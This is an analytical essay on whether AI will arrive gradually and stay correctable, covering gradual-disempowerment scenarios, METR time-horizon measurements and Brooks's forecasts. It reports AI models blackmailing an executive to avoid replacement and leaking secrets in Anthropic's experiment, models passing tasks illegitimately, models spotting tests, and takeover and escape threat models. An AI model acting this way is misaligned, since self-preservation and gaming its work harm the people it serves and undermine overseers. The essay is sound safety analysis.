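Wentworth argues that people will probably survive anyway in worlds where trial and error works, so researchers who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on worlds where it fails. Someone who thought those worlds rare could still follow this advice, so his essay does not show that trial and error is likely to fail. His division between the two kinds of world is also too sharp, since feedback can be partly reliable and researchers can sometimes improve it. For example, they might safely reproduce in a small model a failure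 that would be fatal in the real world. How much this protects people depends on whether the small model fails for the same reasons as the large one.

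## How control could be lost slowly, with no sudden event

An intelligence explosion, a treacherous turn and a failed critical try would each bring a moment when AI systems do something that people can no longer prevent. People might also lose control without any such moment, while AI improves steadily and each system does roughly what its owner asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They see a substantial risk of catastrophe even if AI develops as gradually as Brooks expects, because it could take over people's roles in the economy, culture and the state until people have no real influence over them.

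### Why institutions serve people

Governments and markets often treat people badly, but on the whole they feed, house and educate them. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter even more. A government that lets its population become sick and illiterate will collect less tax and have a weaker army, whatever its rulers intended. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

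Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want to earn a living, and the customer can buy it mainly because someone will pay for her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour about 60%. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their wages and with them their power as customers, unless they owned shares or the government gave them money.

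Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI could learn that other work too. Companies would have good reasons to give it that work, since they can copy an AI system cheaply and don't owe it a minimum wage. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder for companies to keep hiring people for those jobs.

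Wages might be an unreliable warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task. A government that watched wages for signs of trouble would see none until quite late.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich world, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

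The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and pass on ideas too. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Conversations that users posted and articles by journalists ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality in models from other companies. Machines reproduce this cultural pattern easily, but it did little harm. Because companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent it, it is so far a better example of the kind of correction Brooks describes than of disempowerment.

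### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

The state is the clearest example of how the process might work. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of the American federal government's revenue. If taxes on people's pay and spending supply 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike that halves those receipts for a month costs the government 40% of that month's revenue, so ministers have a strong reason to negotiate.

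Over the next twenty years, AI takes over most paid work. The government taxes AI companies instead and uses the money to pay every citizen an income. By the end, taxes on people bring in only 10% of government revenue, so an equally large strike costs the government 5%. Each step was reasonable, and voters probably demanded the payments. But citizens now depend on the state for their income. They have little tax money left to withhold, and the state could ruin them by stopping their payments.

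Elections may continue as before, but if AI ran the economy and the police, a government that wanted to cancel one could worry much less about strikes, unpaid taxes and police officers who refused to fire on a crowd.

The payments to citizens are an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. People protect themselves from losses in the economy by relying more on the state, just when the state has less need to please them. The AI companies, as the state's main source of money, also gain influence over its laws and can spend some of their profits on shaping public opinion. Losses in one domain therefore make the others harder to defend. People also might never find a step to refuse, since refusing the payments would leave them poor and refusing the taxes on AI would leave the state without money to help them.

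Countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Kuwait, for instance, gets most of its revenue from oil and charges its citizens no income tax. In May 2024 its emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

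Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, put much of the income into a public fund, and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. So a state may keep serving its citizens even when it no longer needs their taxes. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as nurses, soldiers and officials. A state run largely by AI could do without both their taxes and their work, which no oil state has been able to do.

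### Pursuing what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano, who expects AI to arrive through many small steps, described a related danger in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 blog post. A campaign can see which messages win votes and improve them by trial and error, but it can't learn in the same way whether those votes will help create the kind of society the voters want. AI can try a vast number of strategies for any goal that can be scored, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people care about.

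Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first the system sends patrols to the right streets, and both crime and reports fall. Later it starts discouraging people from reporting crimes, because that is the easiest way to lower the number. Officials notice and choose a better measure, which works for a while. Christiano thinks such fixes would eventually become too complicated for people to design, so people would hand that job to AI as well, and the AI would pursue some measure of whether the fixes were working.

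In this scenario, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and the AI systems' behaviour looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

Governments and companies have long used flawed statistics as targets without losing control of society. Christiano's argument therefore depends on AI being much better at raising scores than at understanding what people meant those scores to measure. Today's language models are fairly good at working out what a vague request means, which is encouraging. But companies still train them partly on ratings and test results, so the pressure he describes remains.

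The second half of *What failure looks like* describes how the slow decline may end abruptly. Some AI systems have come to seek influence for its own sake and have behaved well because that was the best way to get it. Then a war or a cyberattack makes many automated systems fail together, and people can no longer manage without them. Christiano adds a point that is awkward for Brooks. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without that warning they may not pay for expensive precautions.

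### Damage that adds up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two kinds of danger in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A "decisive" risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares it to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

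Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made it hard to agree on facts, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust one another or their governments can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society could have survived any of these problems alone.

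In the disaster Kulveit and colleagues describe, society might run smoothly and grow richer without people in charge. Kasirzadeh instead describes a society that breaks down in a sudden event, so people could have decades to notice its weakness but only days to deal with the collapse.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, which helps explain how a collapse might begin. But world output was above its 2019 level again by 2021, so the pandemic is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

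### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, made the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He complains that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. Real societies argue about new technologies, form movements and pass laws. They also differ, so he finds it unlikely that the United States, China and the European Union would all drift into the same condition.

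His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He expects AI to cause a similar division between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lost work or independence to it. Their conflict could redirect AI long before it became powerful enough to rule anyone. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in the life of a society caused by the expectation of superintelligence. Predictions of disaster could then frighten people into preventing it.

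Jedlička is right that slow scenarios say too little about conflict. Years of unemployment and surveillance would anger voters, who would win some elections. But he overstates his case in saying the scenarios contain no opposing feedback. Christiano describes people repairing bad measures and pushing for reform, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that automated surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect.

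Two of Jedlička's own examples show why resistance might become less effective. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios still needed writers. The Luddites had much less power over their employers, and the British government sent in soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. If AI means employers no longer need workers, a strike won't put pressure on them, however many people join it.

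People would therefore have to resist while others still needed their work. That makes Jedlička's objection fairly strong today, when almost every institution still depends on people, but weaker later. He accepts that the gradual scenarios might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that people could still lose control permanently. Even a successful revolt could come too late to restore what people had lost.

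### If AI does as it is told

Owners can tell obedient AI systems to keep serving people, and voters can pass laws that make the owners do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedience isn't enough, because competition would push each owner towards decisions that nobody would choose for society as a whole. Suppose half the companies in an industry keep people in charge of every important decision and grow by 10% a year, while the other half hand those decisions to AI and grow by 20%. After ten years the cautious companies would have about 30% of the industry, and after 25 years about 10%.

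This calculation wrongly assumes that caution always costs money, as Waymo's lead in driverless cars shows. A government can also impose the same rules on every company in the country. Competition between countries is the harder problem, because there is no world government to make them all accept the same limits.

Kulveit and colleagues also mention England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite owning so much at the start. Owning property today may not protect anyone during very rapid growth. But the entrepreneurs were people. If AI remains obedient, whoever wins the competition will also be human and still able to stop or replace the machines, so the objection succeeds against the claim that all of humanity would lose control. Even then, everyone else could end up with no influence over the few people giving the orders.

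Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He thought a long period of partial control was unlikely. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, unless they had already lost the power to do so, in which case they would soon lose nearly everything else.

Christiano largely accepted that the slow part might not last long. He wrote that if machines had built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) by 2050, nobody would much care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, though he has since become much more pessimistic. As the exchange shows, a "slow" loss of control could pass through many small steps in a year or two, which would give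 people far less time than Brooks has in mind.

### Consent and the chance to change course

Some people would be glad to let AI make decisions for them. A person who follows a doctor's advice hasn't lost control of her life, because she can ignore it or find another doctor. Even Kulveit and colleagues say that a culture made mostly by AI for human audiences would not obviously be bad in itself. They fear that people would be unable to change course if it became harmful. People could welcome every step and still lose control in this sense, and their grandchildren would live with the result without having agreed to any of it.

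The best reason to think Brooks is right is that a slow decline should give people time to change course, but that time helps only if they can still act. Leaded petrol remained on sale for decades after the first warnings, although governments could have banned it at any time. With AI, the power to intervene could itself shrink. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes, because they would have no alternative to a system much stronger than themselves. By then AI would be doing almost everything, and most of the AI systems wouldn't want people to undo the changes.

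That argument assumes the AI systems are misaligned, since obedient ones would help. His other reason applies even to obedient systems. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he imagines a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. Suppose an electricity company lets AI run its grid for thirty years. In the first year, its engineers can take back control within hours. By the thirtieth, they have retired and nobody has learned their job, so the company is less able to reverse its decision despite having had plenty of time to do so.

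### What would count as evidence

AI companies' safety tests would probably miss a slow loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists it as a separate catastrophic risk, but says leading laboratories typically test for dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Such tests examine a model, but a slow loss of control would be spread across thousands of companies and government offices.

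Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also measure how much popular culture people still create and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. None of these measures would prove much alone. Labour's share could fall while voters kept all their power, and a company could let AI make thousands of decisions that a manager could quickly reverse.

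The figures for labour's share of income give some support to both sides. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable for over a century. A narrower official measure, covering only non-farm businesses, fell from above 60% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so AI can't have been the main cause. But the fall shows that labour's share can drop by several percentage points over two decades without any single event that prompts people to object.

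People are also handing more work to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users gave its Claude models a whole task, with little back-and-forth, had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. These figures come from one company's customers and mostly concern tasks such as writing code or documents, so they are weak evidence of who makes the important decisions in a business or a ministry.

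The ability to take work back from AI matters most but is the hardest to measure. In one of the few direct studies, published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. A few months after they got it, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, skills can fade within months, although doctors could presumably regain them with practice.

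A much stronger sign would be an institution that tried to take back a decision from AI and failed, because nobody could do the work or its rivals would have ruined it. Repeated failures of that kind in important institutions would support Kulveit and colleagues. If companies and governments regularly switched off AI systems that had been making their decisions and carried on, that would be good evidence for Brooks. The figures on pay, delegation and medical skill fit both the early stages of a slow loss of control and ordinary automation that people can still reverse.

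### From "not sudden" to "not catastrophic"

Anyone who rejects Brooks's conclusion has to explain why people would keep failing to stop a gradual disaster. In the slow scenarios, they fail because each step benefits whoever takes it, the harm is spread thinly, and people become less able to reverse the process as it goes on. Brooks's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from gradual development alone.

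Brooks could still be right that gradual development will keep AI under control. None of these authors shows that a slow catastrophe is likely, and their argument is weakest where AI stays obedient and governments stay accountable. But to conclude that a gradual change won't be catastrophic, Brooks also has to assume that people will recognise the danger while they still have the power to act on it. Norway's history suggests that this depends partly on the order of events, because its citizens had firm control of their government before the oil money arrived. Most democracies are in a similar position with AI today, since they still need their citizens' work and taxes and can still write rules for taking decisions back from AI.

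## How gradually AI has advanced and spread: the measurements

How long people have to write such rules depends on how fast AI improves and spreads. Brooks expects many intermediate systems and no sudden jump, and researchers can now check this against the history of other technologies and measurements of AI itself. So far he is mostly right that there are no great jumps, but new systems have followed one another much faster than he had in mind.

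### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for sudden leaps in the history of technology. The researchers collected likely examples, such as the cotton gin and nuclear weapons, and found historical data for each. They then extended the earlier trend in each measure and counted how many years early the advance had come. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early. AI Impacts counted any jump of more than ten years, called those of more than 100 years large, and judged a jump robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

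The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its trend.

The 32% figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. The historical records are also patchy. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of AI authors, wrote in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* that closer checking might change the list of ten by one or two events, but that she would be surprised if it gained or lost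 more than three.

Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Six is a small number, but the pattern favours Brooks, since a superintelligence would have to be good at nearly everything. However, a danger may depend on a single feature. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective, yet the leap in energy per kilogram allowed one aircraft to destroy a city.

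Two of the trends concerned AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition made no such jump in 2012 either, with AlexNet, the program that led much of the field to take up deep learning, but the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them hard to find in a field that moves as fast as AI. If a capability doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump is a sudden improvement of more than 100,000-fold. A system could arrive two years early and astonish everyone without AI Impacts counting it. The historical record is therefore good evidence against an overnight leap from ordinary software to superintelligence, but it provides little evidence about jumps of a year or two. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous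 progress around the development of AGI* finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the investigation's main authors, and his later scenario, *AI 2027*, reaches catastrophe without a single large jump.

### METR's time horizon

AI progress is difficult to plot as a single trend because the tests keep becoming too easy for new models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a scale that could cover both weak and strong systems. It rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

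METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when *t* equals *h*.

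In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole series and about every 131 days since 2023. With the older set of tasks, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 had been 165 days, so the estimate depends noticeably on the choice of tasks.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of the best public models of February and March 2026 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. At an 80% success rate, their horizon was only about an hour and a half. METR also thought companies' unreleased models had probably reached 16 hours or more. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had passed, because the model had not done the work legitimately.

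By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. Progress was still exponential where a computer could check the answer, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

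The trend matters more to the gradual-arrival premise than the individual time horizons do, and it is also more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

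A straight line on METR's chart may not mean steady improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. Earlier progress may have looked faster than it was partly because models were crossing this range. Recent models are well past it, so this range can't explain their gains.

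A more serious objection is that success on tidy benchmark tasks is a poor guide to success on untidy real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% reliability, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was testing extrapolations from benchmark scores, so the gap doesn't show that METR's own measurements are wrong by that much.

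The 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is about five doublings, which would take 22 months at METR's recent pace. If the gap stays that size, people gain almost two years. Naam argues that it is growing, which would give them longer.

### How a smooth average can hide a jump

METR's curve summarises results on more than a hundred tasks, and a model's results on any one task can differ a lot from the curve. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

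Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and each month's new model masters one more of them. The average score rises gradually, by one percentage point a month, even though models go from never completing a given task to always completing it in a single month. If one of the tasks is breaking into a bank's network, the bank will face a sudden change that hardly shows in the average score.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in about a year. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 with 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best system at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored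 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Steady improvement could explain much of that change, though a freelancer might reasonably call it a jump. A project usually fails if any important part of it does. Suppose each project has 20 steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 83% of the time will complete about 2.4% of projects, while one that gets each step right 95.7% of the time will complete about 41%. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore turn a nearly useless worker into a serious competitor. This is only an illustration, since real projects differ in length and errors don't occur independently.

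Brooks can count this as gradual, since several systems of intermediate ability came in between, but the people who were supposed to learn from those systems had 13 months to do it. The index measures the quality of finished work rather than how many clients have replaced their freelancers, so it doesn't show that AI had taken two-fifths of the market.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The trend may be getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these fields, partly because a computer can check the answers, so Epoch AI cautioned that other abilities might not have sped up as much.

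The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records of test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

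METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with the research. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone and calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

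These figures are much less certain than "twice as fast" makes them sound. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later gains look larger than they were. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. And the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where AI was already improving fastest.

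METR's team fitted a steeper line to the recent scores, but a jump could also explain part of the rise. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, and suggested that Anthropic's larger Mythos models had brought a substantial jump, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. With so few models on the graph, it is hard to tell a jump from a steeper trend. Either way, the extra progress amounts to about one year at the old rate, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

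### Invention and diffusion

Brooks's case for calm depends at least as much on technology spreading slowly. But customers' spending on AI is growing quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

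In his January scorecard, Brooks admits that the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him. Its total number of launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or 38% a year, which he calls a very high rate for a complex technology. The AI companies' revenue grew even more in two years, about fifteenfold. The comparison is a little unfair because companies can copy software almost for free, but for the same reason, the history of hardware may be a poor guide to the spread of AI.

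Individuals took up AI faster than organisations did. By October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI said it had 800 million weekly users. The Census Bureau found that only 9.7% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023.

Effects on productivity have been harder to find. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots should be useful. They reported in 2025 that chatbots had saved users about 3% of their working time but made no measurable difference to pay or hours. Those workers were using the much weaker models of 2023 and 2024. But in November 2026, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman still called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised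 American GDP by about 0.3%.

Physical automation has been even slower. Brooks cites an estimate that Waymo had about 1,800 driverless taxis in August 2025, in a country with roughly 260 million cars. Humanoid robots are only beginning to do useful work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that one had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but this was a proof of concept.

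So Brooks is broadly right that AI spreads slowly in factories, on roads and in most offices. But this doesn't hold back AI research, because laboratories can use their own new models immediately, as the AI Futures Project pointed out.

### Brooks's own forecasts

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In mid-2026, he settled seven of them before their dates arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which left 19 open. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

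| What Brooks forecast in 2018 | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| A driverless taxi that can pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city no earlier than 2032 | By the start of 2025 Waymo had a service much like this in San Francisco, with remote human help | Too pessimistic, unless the human help disqualifies it |
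| Electric cars at 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027 | Their share was below 8.5% in 2025 | Right |
| A robot that delivers parcels inside the front door no earlier than 2028 | Brooks had seen no convincing demonstration by mid-2026 | Very probably right |
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning between 2023 and 2027 | Language models took that place in 2023 | Right about the date |

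"No earlier than" forecasts are easier to get right than they look, because the forecaster is right if nothing happens before the date given. But in 2018 Brooks was disagreeing with people who ran the industry, and he judged the difficulty of driving better than the companies trying to automate it. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars, most of them by senior executives. None of the 18 that had fallen due by the end of 2025 had come true.

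Brooks thinks he was too optimistic overall. He expected more progress on robots that can lift an elderly person out of bed or find their way around a cluttered house. He also expected a city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now doubts that any will. These are good forecasts about machines that have to deal with stairs, traffic and frail people.

His record on software is weaker. He predicted that something big would follow deep learning and that researchers had already published the key idea, but he admits he didn't know it would be language models. None of his 2018 forecasts concerned programming, where AI has since advanced especially fast. His outdated 2017 remark that programs understood code less well than a beginning student isn't on the scorecard, because it wasn't a forecast.

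In January 2026 Brooks acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants but described programming as a narrow field. It is a narrow part of the economy, since most people don't write software, but it matters more to this argument because AI companies build their next models largely by writing and testing code. A forecaster can therefore be right about taxis, parcels and hospital beds for 30 years and still fail to predict developments inside AI laboratories.

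### If a repair takes nine months

Even steady growth in AI capability can make faults difficult to correct. Suppose a company needs nine months to notice a fault in its AI, find the cause, develop a repair and deliver it to every user. If capability doubles once a year, it will grow by a factor of 2^(9/12), or about 1.7, in that time. If it doubles every four months, roughly the pace of METR's time horizon since 2023, it will grow by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. To limit growth to a factor of 1.7 at the faster pace, the company would have to complete the whole process in three months.

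A model that can complete a ten-hour programming task isn't twice as dangerous as one that can complete a five-hour task, and it may be no more dangerous at all, because danger also depends on what the model tends to do, what people allow it to do, and how well they can stop it. Danger might stay low through several doublings of task length and then rise sharply when a model learns one skill, such as breaking out of the computer system that contains it. The calculation only shows how different the newest model may be from the one that engineers set out to repair.

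Sienicki and Sienicki call this control lag. They note that existing restrictions may also work on the new model, and that a company can delay a release until the repair is ready. As progress speeds up, a delay of a few months puts the company further behind its competitors.

Waymo has an easier version of the problem. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm this. So many requests came in at once that cars blocked junctions while they waited for a reply. Three days later the company explained the failure and said it was updating the whole fleet. Waymo cars caused long traffic jams again on 4 July 2026, though Brooks doesn't say whether the cause was similar. Waymo adds only a few cities a year, so a repaired car does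 much the same job as the faulty one, and engineers can apply nearly everything they learned.

AI companies may also be slow to realise how fast their models are advancing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Almost four months had passed by then, or nearly one doubling at the recent pace measured by METR, and any delay in recognising a warning adds to the time it takes to act on it.

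### Gradual on whose clock

The premise that AI will arrive gradually has held up well so far. AI has reached its present level through dozens of models, and no measurement shows a jump close to the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses. The premise is about superintelligence, which nobody has built, so this record can't rule out a later jump. But anyone who expects one now has to explain why AI would depart from its own history and that of most other technologies.

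Whether progress feels gradual depends on how often a person sees it. Engineers at an AI company see the smallest steps. Using METR's graph, dprkay estimates that two of Anthropic's unreleased versions differed from public models by only about three weeks of progress. A hospital that reviews its software every three years would see the same progress as one large jump.

Governments have responded slowly compared with the pace of AI development. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. At METR's long-run rate, the time horizon of the best models would have grown about 70-fold in that time. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to rework the bill to address general-purpose models before passing it.

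Brooks's sense of pace comes from factories that update their software three times in twenty years, and by that standard AI has hardly begun to spread. His correction premise holds only if companies and governments learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. They have had time to do so with driverless taxis. The models that write software and help design their successors have advanced in small steps, but these have come only a few months apart, which is less time than most institutions take to change a rule.

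## What tests on models show: whether weaker systems reveal the danger first

Institutions may need years to learn from a model in everyday use, but researchers can test it in weeks, often before its public release. They can also stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen. If Brooks's early-warning premise is right, these tests should reveal dangerous traits in fairly weak models, while the traits are still mild and easy to see. Tests since 2025 have found several such traits. But newer models often identify a situation as a possible test, which makes their good behaviour less reassuring.

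### A model facing replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on "agentic misalignment", its term for an AI agent acting against the organisation it works for. The researchers put each model in charge of email at an invented company and gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but the researchers had deliberately left few other ways to prevent the replacement.

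"Agentic Misalignment" tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions against such behavior made blackmail less common but didn't stop it. In a related experiment, the models could leak company secrets to a competitor. Many did so under pressure, but almost none did when the company shared the model's goal and had no plans to replace it.

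*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a summary in which Anthropic reported "at least some willingness" to cause harm in models from every major provider it tested. At the time, the company knew of no such case in real use.

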